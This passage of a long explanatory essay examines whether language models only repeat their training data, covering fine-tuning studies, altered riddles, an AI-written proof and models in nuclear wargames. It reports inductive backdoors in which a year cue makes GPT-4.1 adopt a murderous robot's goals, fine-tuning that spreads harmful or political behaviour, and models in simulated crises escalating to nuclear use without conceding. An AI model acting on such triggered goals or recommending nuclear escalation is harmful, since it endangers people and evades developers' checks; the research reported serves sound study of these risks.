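The rise began shortly before the cutoffs. One likely reason is that writers go on discussing an event for decades, so a collection ending in 1930 contains much less about 1929 than about 1900. Similarly, if an archive of decisions adds to its record of each case over time, its newest cases, which are usually the most relevant, are the least complete.

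Surprise also doesn't measure how well talkie can answer questions about an event. Luo and colleagues tested this ability by describing events and asking models to explain them and give the year. On events before its cutoff, the base version of talkie answered 2.9% of the questions fully correctly, and the version with further training answered 34.5%. That training used old encyclopedias and other reference books, so it may have added some facts, but most of the improvement probably came from teaching the model to answer questions. A model's failure to produce a fact is therefore weak evidence that the fact was missing from its records.

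Some later text got into talkie's training data despite a filter. Levine and colleagues show it naming Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listing New Deal laws. It also produced details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. In Luo and colleagues' test, the version with later training gave no fully correct answers about 1,025 events after 1930. It gave correct information without the right year for 0.9% of them, or about nine events. The leak is small on this measure, but the test would not detect any later attitudes or turns of phrase that talkie had absorbed.

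Leaks are hard to prevent because an old document can contain newer text, such as a modern introduction or footnote. Luo and colleagues traced one of their model's leaks, about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a catalogue that dated every volume of a series by the year the series began. Later training can also cause leaks. Levine and colleagues used one modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers, and then fine-tuned talkie on conversations with another modern model. After this stage, a smaller version of talkie wrote in bulleted lists.

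### Programming without computers

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained only on text from before 1931 could write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. Each prompt contained a few example programs and a new problem, which the models had 100 attempts to solve. They did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly as the researchers used more computation.

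All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoding function. It copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions.

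The minus sign may reflect an understanding of inverses, since that understanding would produce a minus sign in that place. But counting the problems a model solves at least once in 100 attempts also rewards luck. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100. The result shows that a model can produce correct answers in a notation absent from its training data if the prompt supplies examples. So far those answers have stayed very close to the examples.

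### Old bird names and a change of century

Training on a small amount of old text can make a modern model behave as if it were in the past. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three passes through 208 examples in which a user asked for a species of bird and the answer was a 19th-century name no longer in use. Afterwards, the model also answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the 19th century. It gave the number of American states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

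Other datasets changed the model's answers in other ways. After training on the German names of cities that are now in Poland or the Czech Republic, it answered as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. After training to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, it gave pro-Israel answers to political questions. Since the changes depended on the content of the data, fine-tuning by itself is unlikely to be the cause.

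Betley and colleagues explain the bird result by comparing three ways the model could behave. It could remain a modern assistant, act as if it were the 19th century on every subject, or do so only when the subject is birds. A modern assistant is very unlikely to give old bird names, so training moves the model away from that behaviour. But the other two behaviours fit the examples equally well.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why more bird names would not help. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the general 19th-century behaviour over the birds-only behaviour. Each old bird name is equally likely under both, so the odds are still 100 to 1 after 208 examples, or after 208,000. A modern answer to an ordinary question has a probability of 1% under the general behaviour and 99% under the birds-only behaviour, so adding one such example lowers the odds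 to about 1 to 1.

The 100 to 1 ratio comes from pretraining. The pretraining data includes a great many 19th-century writers, but nobody who writes like a Victorian only when discussing birds. Betley and colleagues suggest that this makes the general behaviour simpler for the network to represent, but they describe this as speculation. They have no theory that predicts which broad change a given dataset will cause.

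In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the benevolent goals of the robot in the later *Terminator* films. When a prompt then gave the year as 1984, the year the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of the robot in that film, even though every fine-tuning example had shown benevolent ones. The model learned which character to play from the fine-tuning data and drew the rest of that character's behaviour from the older records.

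Anyone who relies on the training loss to monitor fine-tuning can miss a large change in how a model behaves. The researchers trained models to act like a particular US president when the prompt contained a code with that president's number, then tested them on numbers missing from the training data. Some training runs failed this test. In others, accuracy on the missing numbers jumped from chance to perfect with no corresponding change in the training loss.

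### Two hundred answers about economics

Many organisations fine-tune language models on their own answers to customers or staff. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, describes a test of data closer to this than Victorian bird names. The researchers wrote 200 questions about economics and had a language model answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were dry and defensible, and mentioned no parties or politicians. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

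They then asked about other subjects, such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and had another model score the political lean of the answers from 0 to 1. On average, the right-leaning data moved answers 0.186 to the right and the left-leaning data moved them 0.168 to the left. Training on fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a human resources consultant, moved them 0.152 to the left. Scores on a test of school mathematics stayed within a percentage point of the original model's, so checking only for lost ability would not have revealed the political shift.

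Training on the balanced answers also moved the model to the right. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-wing associations. Alternatively, GPT-4.1 may have already leaned left, and the balanced data may have weakened that lean. Under either explanation, some of the shift measured for the right-leaning data was probably not caused by its slant. On an existing test based on opinion surveys, the changes were small, from 0.05 to 0.01 with right-leaning data and to 0.07 with left-leaning data.

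According to the researchers' ICML poster, one model gave an extreme answer to a harmless-looking question 28% of the time. But the model trained on right-leaning economics became more extreme in both directions. Its average score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions designed to draw out hard-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions designed to draw out hard-left ones. If the model had simply adopted a right-wing outlook, its score on the hard-left questions should not have risen. Fine-tuning may also have weakened the training that stops GPT-4.1 from going along with leading questions.

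The odds calculation suggests mixing the economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data as a remedy, but this worked only partly. The right-leaning model still shifted significantly in two of ten subject areas. The left-leaning model still shifted significantly in all ten, though by about half as much as before. Putting five of the training answers in the original model's prompt, without fine-tuning, moved its answers in the same direction but usually by less. This test takes little compute, so a developer can use it as a warning before training, although it misses some of the effects.

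Both studies mainly used GPT-4.1, now an old model, and Graham and colleagues did not test models that reason before answering. When they repeated the experiment on Gemma-3, a smaller open model, the shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. The model's size may explain some of the weakness of these shifts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied a related effect, in which fine-tuning on insecure computer code or bad medical advice makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects. The effect was consistent in models with over 200 billion parameters but not in those with under 70 billion, though the study covered only 12 models.

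The effect also depends on the model's earlier training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some copies became more harmful and others slightly safer. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on one task can make the effects of a second round spread more widely, even when the two rounds teach different behaviours. An organisation that checks only its fine-tuning data therefore misses part of what determines the result.

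### Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

We can test more directly whether a model repeats its records by altering a well-known puzzle so that the usual answer is wrong. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues did this with 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. The researchers gave both versions of each riddle to nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and divided them among 100 people.

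| Who answered | Correct on real riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. To check for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked for the rest. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the real version and to get the altered version wrong. This is the strongest evidence, because general ability should help with both versions.

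Fascendini and colleagues accept that looking for a trick may be rational. Nearly every text that begins like a riddle and ends with "How is this possible?" has one, so a model that minimises log loss should expect it. But they argue that the models still failed to check whether the question they were given needed a trick. The models had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation, and none used a mode that let it reason first, which made checking harder.

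Models seem to do better when they reason before answering. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight pairs of models on probability problems, with one model in each pair working through the problem before answering. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook exercises but 59% on 20 problems with counterintuitive answers. The reasoning versions generally did better on the counterintuitive problems, and the best of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84%. When the researchers disguised famous paradoxes without changing the mathematics, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. Some of the stronger models recognised the original anyway, so the true effect of losing the familiar wording may be larger.

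One problem changed the Monty Hall puzzle so that the contestant should not switch doors. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. The contestant should then switch, which wins two times in three. In the new version, sheep replace the goats, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. The host chooses at random from the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, and opens one to reveal the sheep the contestant doesn't want.

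If the contestant's door hides the wanted sheep, the host always reveals the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time, and if it hides the ordinary sheep, never. Once the host has revealed the ordinary sheep, the contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the wanted sheep as the car. Staying wins two times in three, but several models recommended switching.

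When they made these mistakes, the language models behaved more like the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the answer to the most similar past case, than like the image classifiers, whose outputs drifted towards an average on unfamiliar inputs. Copying is especially dangerous when a new case resembles a famous one in every respect except the one that matters, as a military crisis might.

Older results of this kind quickly went out of date. Avena and colleagues describe early work in which GPT-3.5 made classic errors of human judgment, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. They also describe later work in which GPT-4 got over 90% of such questions right, and they found that the latest models no longer made those errors on the original questions. But part of that improvement could come from the models recognising the questions, so researchers now alter them.

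*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removed some of the evidence from UK Linguistics Olympiad puzzles and found that leading models gave answers they could not have worked out from what remained. The models might have memorised the published solutions or guessed from languages they had seen more of, and the study does not separate these two explanations for the mistakes.

The models in the riddle and probability tests are also no longer the best available. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. A model that could only repeat its records would do badly on these games. However, the games are not altered versions of famous puzzles, so the score doesn't show whether newer models still give the familiar answer when a question has been altered.

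### A proof that no record contained

The clearest cases of language models producing something absent from their training data come from mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the 1970s. It concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20 × 20 grid, each is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes several thousand steps, and the question was whether the permanent has one too.

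It does not. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains Anthropic's proof in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an *n* × *n* grid is at least

2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/3)),

where *c* is some positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. The exponent on the right keeps growing with *n*, so the cost eventually exceeds *n*², *n*³ and every other fixed power. A few months earlier, Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, had picked out as a favourite another AI result on the same problem, a lower bound that grows only slightly faster than *n*².

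The proof does use older ideas. According to Fortnow, it splits the problem into two cases with a variant of a tool that the mathematician Volker Strassen developed. It settles one case with an argument about the rank of matrices and the other by diagonalization, a technique Fortnow surveyed in 2000. But the best-known research programme on the problem had relied on algebraic geometry, which the proof barely uses. A model that only continued the literature in its most common direction would have taken a different approach. The computer program Lean has checked the proof, so its correctness doesn't depend on whether it resembles earlier work.

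Language models do less well on tests of everyday research. Epoch AI, a research group, grades models on tasks from its own work against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65% in October 2026. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard, although the best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

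*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes similar behaviour in agents that worked for days on the questions behind two unpublished papers, whose findings they could not look up. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. They responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing direction, and they finished with more than half of their budget unspent.

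One likely reason for the contrast is that a program can check a proof but cannot confirm that a research plan is good. Lean can verify an unfamiliar proof, so developers can reward a model for a correct one that resembles nothing in its training data. Without such a check for research plans, a model depends more on what good plans have looked like in the past.

The samples also differ. Anthropic and OpenAI published their successes, so a count of published proofs leaves out the problems their models failed to solve. Epoch AI chose its tasks first and then graded whatever the models produced, so its results show how models usually perform, whereas the proofs show the best they can do. An organisation that asks a model for one decision and can't check the answer should expect something closer to the usual performance.

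## Military crises: few real cases and many invented ones

A government in a military crisis usually gets one attempt at each decision and can't check beforehand whether it is right. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Officials may still ask a model to interpret intelligence or suggest responses, and its suggestions will depend partly on which crises were in its training data.

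### What the catalogues record

The International Crisis Behavior Project, an academic database, lists 512 crises between 1918 and 2021. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, define a crisis as a situation in which a state's leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. Several states can be in the same crisis, so the database has 1,131 entries for individual states. If each entry supplied one decision, the database would provide less than a tenth as many training examples as Keir and colleagues got from one medical school.

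The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers 1816 to 2014 and has a lower threshold, aiming to include every case in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Jones, Bremer and Singer (1996) counted over 2,000 such disputes up to 1992. The project has systematically recorded the separate incidents within each dispute only since 1993. For earlier disputes, a model could learn how serious the dispute became, but not the sequence of moves that led there. The coding also takes judgment. In a single revision, the project changed 74 of the nearly 150 disputes that scholars had queried.

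A disagreement that leaders settled before anyone made a threat doesn't meet this catalogue's definition of a dispute. A model trained on the catalogue would therefore have few examples of the quiet concessions that prevent confrontations.

Few of the recorded cases resemble a crisis between nuclear powers. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, when no other country had any. No two nuclear-armed states have fought each other with nuclear weapons.

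### An outcome that never varies

Suppose a developer has records of 50 crises between nuclear-armed states and trains a model to predict whether a crisis will end in a nuclear exchange. The label is "no" in every record. The model minimizes log loss by giving an exchange zero probability whatever the features are, and it will then be right about every held-out case. But it can't learn which features make an exchange more likely, because the records contain no exchanges to compare with the other cases.

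A record of 50 crises without a nuclear exchange fits very different levels of risk. If each crisis had a 1% chance of ending in an exchange, the chance of avoiding one in all 50 would be 61%. At 5% per crisis, it would still be 8%. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) raises the possibility of survivorship bias, since the norm against using nuclear weapons may look strong only because no crisis has yet put it under enough pressure.

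The developer could instead train the model to predict how governments responded. These labels vary, since some governments made threats and others negotiated. But no response in the archive, however reckless, led to a nuclear exchange, so the record can't show which responses came close to causing one.

Outcomes that do vary, such as conventional war, can also mislead a model. Suppose 100 crises look identical in a catalogue. In 60 of them, the government knew from secret intelligence that its adversary was probably bluffing, so it threatened force, and war followed in six. In the other 40, it knew that the adversary was serious, so it negotiated, and war followed in four. War followed each response 10% of the time, so a model trained on the catalogue will treat threats as no more dangerous than talks. But suppose that threatening a serious adversary leads to war half the time. A government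 that relied on the model and made threats in all 100 crises would fight 26 wars instead of 10.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy considered air strikes on the Soviet missiles but chose a naval blockade, so nobody can observe what the strikes would have led to. Courts have a similar problem, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, but researchers could compare lenient and strict judges who saw similar people. Only one American government handled the missile crisis, so there is no similar comparison to make. Kennedy also privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, which the American and Soviet governments kept secret for years. A catalogue compiled from public statements during those years would have given the blockade too much of the credit for the outcome.

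### Warning systems trained in peacetime

Satellites and radars produce far more data than diplomats do. The argument for using AI to analyse these data is that an intercontinental missile takes at most half an hour to arrive, so faster analysis would give leaders more time to think. But nearly all the data come from peacetime. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) describes the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely for nuclear decisions.

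If a developer uses real sensor records to train a model to detect nuclear attacks, the right answer in every example is "no attack". Tests on these records can measure how often the model raises a false alarm, but not how often it would miss an attack. To measure missed attacks, the developer has to use hypothetical data from simulated attacks.

The inputs are also likely to change in a crisis. Both sides may move their forces, fly more patrols and try to deceive each other's sensors. This would be a covariate shift at the time when mistakes do the most harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists deception and the availability of sensors among the things that can skew military data. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that wrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, warns in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* that a system might predict accurately in peacetime, gain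 its operators' trust and then fail in a crisis.

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. As Messmer recounts, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided this was probably a false alarm. He thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new. The alarm was false because the system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles.

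Petrov's doubts would have been reasonable even with a much better system. Suppose an attack occurs on one day in a million, and the system always detects it but also raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Then only about one alarm in a thousand will be real. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, however. The true probability would be higher in a crisis, and we cannot estimate it from historical records.

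### Inventing the missing cases

Because there are few real military crises to study, militaries and researchers invent others. In a wargame, people play commanders or political leaders in an imagined conflict. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, describe wargames as a way to study human judgment where real data are scarce. They argue that much of a game's value lies in how and why players reach their decisions, which the players discuss with the organisers afterwards. A model trained only on the final choices would miss this information.

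Whoever designs a simulated crisis decides what the players know and what follows from each action. In Payne's game, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. A model rewarded for winning would learn that escalation works, but it would be learning this from Payne's rule rather than from real wars.

This problem is older than language models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) cites Emery's history of wargaming in the 1950s. When the US military tried replacing human players with computer models, play became more "rational" but involved more use of nuclear weapons. The suggested explanation is that the computer models had no empathy or moral values.

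Human wargame players know that nobody will die. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets tested how much this kind of knowledge matters in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), using a choice between letting five mice receive an electric shock and shocking one other mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but participants facing the mice did not know that. People who only imagined the choice were about twice as likely to leave the five mice to be shocked. Participants' answers to imagined dilemmas also did not predict what they did when the choice seemed real. The experiment is too different from a war to show whether wargame players are too aggressive or too cautious, but it does show that hypothetical choices can differ from real ones on average and fail to predict what a particular person will do.

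What governments say during real crises can differ from what they would do. Panda and Reddie point out that deterrence depends on adversaries believing a state's threats, so official statements exaggerate the willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, and records of those meetings rarely become training data.

Authors can also write hypothetical data to contain particular decisions. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 medical triage scenarios, in which a medic has to decide whom to treat first. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios around six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and sticking to protocol. Each scenario's author labelled the answers as expressing a high or low level of an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels.

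This design labels every option, whereas a historical archive usually records one decision per case. A developer can therefore ask for a risk-averse or a risk-tolerant decision and check the result. When Hu and colleagues asked one model for high levels of the attributes, its accuracy was 83%, compared with 49% without such instructions. For low levels, accuracy rose from 51% to 86%. They described the attribute in the prompt and combined ten answers, with no further training.

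But accuracy here means agreement with the researchers' labels, which they designed to be obvious from the definitions. The scores therefore show that the model could recognise what the researchers meant by fairness, not that a fair medic would make the same choice with real patients. The evidence about sticking to protocol comes from only three of the 62 scenarios.

### Experts and models in the same wargame

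Lamparth and colleagues ran the same crisis game with 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and with three language models. In the game, set in 2026, an American carrier group encounters many Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Players first recommend a response and rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the players respond again. The researchers asked each model to simulate teams of six people, with backgrounds drawn from the first 107 experts, and ran 80 games for each set-up.

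For 16 of the 21 possible actions, the rate at which GPT-3.5 chose the action did not differ significantly from the experts' rate. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less by this measure. With only 48 human teams, the comparison may have missed some sizeable differences.

The models were poor at representing different kinds of people. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the actions a team chose. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt emphasised that they had to discuss their options. A researcher who used these models to generate more wargame data would get teams that were all very similar.

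Adding a list of the president's priorities to the briefing unexpectedly made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. The priorities were, in order, protecting American service members, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would play.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne used newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union between about 1958 and 1962. The models played 21 games, and each played against itself once. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

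In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it at least threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
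| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, by accident |

The game's software created the accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear action with a more extreme one, to imitate mistakes in real crises. Before these changes, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

Kennedy and Khrushchev, whom the profiles resemble, got through their crises without using nuclear weapons. Models that repeated the decisions of that period would have been more careful. Payne's result is therefore evidence against the simplest fear, that a model will just do what past leaders did.

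The rules explain some of the escalation. The more aggressive side gained territory, and some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. Deadlines added to the pressure, because a player who is losing on the final turn has little reason to hold back when the game ends before the consequences arrive. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the effect of the deadline can't be fully separated from the effect of the scenario.

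### Asking for one recommendation at a time

In Jensen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, models make one recommendation in each of 151 scenarios, with no territory to win. Of these scenarios, 76 concern escalation. Two specialists in international relations wrote them all, drawing on academic research and on the two catalogues of past crises. The researchers then varied which country had to decide and sometimes added sentences about a threat to its survival and a possible nuclear strike, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

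The models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The share of answers with either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Actual use of nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of any model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

Part of the gap between this result and Payne's 20 games out of 21 arises because Payne counted whole games, while the benchmark counts single decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap must come from the set-up or the models. For example, Payne's players had to respond to an opponent who was also escalating.

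The models often gave different answers to the same prompt, even though the researchers changed only the order of the options between runs. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model gave its most likely answer 84.5% of the time on every prompt, all five answers would also agree on 43% of prompts, but at least four would agree on 83%. In fact, at least four agreed on only 67%, so the models must have been much less consistent on some prompts than on others.

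An official who asks a model only once will not see this variation. If the model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, most officials will see a moderate recommendation and a few will be advised to make the threat. Neither group will be able to tell from that one answer that the model might have answered differently.

The country in the scenario mattered more than the added sentences. Across all the models, the share of nuclear options was 31% when North Korea had to decide and 10% when the United States did. The added sentences raised a model's rate by at most eight percentage points. The rates may differ between countries partly because the models repeat what each state has said about its own policy. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers about China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences bias, because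 some may be appropriate given that states have different nuclear policies.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in their earlier *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, which tested seven older models on 400 scenarios about foreign policy in general. The models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also escalated significantly less than three of the other models. A ranking of countries or models in one kind of crisis may therefore not hold in another.

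The list of options also affects the answers. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts from the 2026 benchmark, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original options of cooperating or refusing did not allow. A model trained on the original answers would not learn about conditional cooperation from them.

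The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so it shows that models differ from one another but not whether they are quicker to threaten nuclear force than the experts who would otherwise give the advice.

### How easily escalation can be reduced

Changing a few words or one setting can make a large difference. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight copies of a model each led an invented country for 14 days. Each day, the countries chose among 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at the start, and none showed a significant decline in escalation by the end.

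In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the version that began without a conflict, using Mistral-7B, a small open model. They changed either the temperature or the prompt and ran ten simulations for each change.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
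| Ask the model to consider how to avoid unintended responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

As with the chess models, lowering the temperature removes rare extreme choices, but this helps only if the model's most likely action is restrained. If its most likely response to a crisis were a nuclear threat, a lower temperature would produce more threats.

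Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their evidence is encouraging but narrow. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because they expected it to escalate more than the models in the original study. Yet its escalation score before any changes was 6.37, lower than the 9.78 for GPT-4 and 20.87 for GPT-3.5 that Rivera and colleagues reported for the same scenario. Even with the changes, escalation rose during the simulations, though it ended about 40% lower than without them. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals, so their results don't show whether the model was sensibly restrained or gave in too easily.

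### Does strategic writing make models escalate?

Panda and Reddie suggest that models escalate because of what strategists have written. The best-known books on nuclear strategy, by Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn and others, analyse threats, commitment and resolve. Scholars have written much less about how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is a larger war. A model that learned from this literature would have seen many more examples of reasoning towards escalation than away from it. Rivera and colleagues proposed a similar explanation in 2024 and left it for future experiments to test. Panda and Reddie call the explanation plausible and don't claim to have tested it.

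Some results fit the idea that models learn to escalate in pretraining. The models in Payne's games wrote about credibility and windows of opportunity much as strategists do, and they never made a concession. When Rivera and colleagues tested the base version of GPT-4, about 7% of its actions were nuclear, compared with none for the ordinary GPT-4. If later training suppresses a tendency to escalate, the tendency may have come from pretraining.

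However, the base model may have been choosing badly. Picking at random from 27 actions would select any given one 3.7% of the time, so 7% is not far from what chance could produce. One of its explanations for a nuclear attack ended "We have it! Let's use it", which doesn't sound like reasoning learned from strategists such as Schelling.

Payne's results also count against a simple version of the claim. Under the same Cold War framing, Claude escalated steadily while GPT-5.2 held back until a deadline approached. GPT-5.2's training text was the same with and without a deadline, so the text cannot by itself explain the change. Strategic writing may still have influenced GPT-5.2, since it also describes desperate leaders taking risks. Comparing the two models does not isolate that influence, because the companies do not disclose their training data and the models differ in other ways. Payne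 suspects that human feedback during later training made GPT-5.2 more restrained, but he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI.

Two other results suggest causes besides training text. The computer models of the 1950s also made nuclear use more common, although they had not learned from strategic writing. When Elbaum and Panter put a summary of research on escalation into the prompt, the score fell slightly instead of rising. But that summary emphasised the risk of misunderstanding, and a prompt may affect a model differently from training.

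A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same text except for the works on strategy, then have both play the same games. One copy would get the usual literature, and the other would get more about de-escalation and ending wars. None of the wargame experiments described here did this. The fine-tuning studies by Betley and Graham and their colleagues make an effect plausible, since training on a few hundred answers about birds or economics changed how GPT-4.1 answered on other subjects. But fine-tuning on one narrow subject is a much more concentrated influence than a small number of strategy books among trillions of words of training text. For now, the evidence that the rules of the game, the prompt and the temperature affect escalation is stronger than the evidence that strategic writing does.

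### A crisis unlike any in the record

In January 2025, Scharre argued that AI should stay out of nuclear command partly because "AI systems are terrible at adapting to novelty". He said he would expect AI to fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis, and he asked what the training data for nuclear war would be.

The proof of VP ≠ VNP shows that this is out of date as a general statement about AI. But a computer could check that proof, while a government in a crisis may not learn that it has misjudged its adversary until the adversary attacks. Scharre's point about the missing data still holds, for testing as much as for training.

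Payne's games include some evidence about how models handle a sudden change in an adversary's behaviour. In one, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. On turn 19, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted a large conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but gave more weight to the opponent's record and predicted only another threat.

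People make this mistake too, and no living leader has experience of a nuclear war. Petrov had never seen a nuclear attack either. He reached the right answer by considering what an attacker would want to achieve, which doesn't require records of past attacks. A model trained only on sensor readings can't reason this way. A language model can, as the explanations in Payne's games show, but the inconsistent answers in Jensen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark are a reason to doubt that it does so reliably.

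## Ways to make a model depart from past decisions

Exploration means choosing some cases partly for what they will teach, not only for how well they are likely to turn out. For example, a company that usually rejects a certain kind of applicant can interview a few such applicants and see how they do. This deliberately creates the variation that Cowgill found so useful in inconsistent recruiters. Exploration isn't always possible, since a government can't stage a nuclear crisis to find out where an untried response would lead.

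### Interviewing people the company would have rejected

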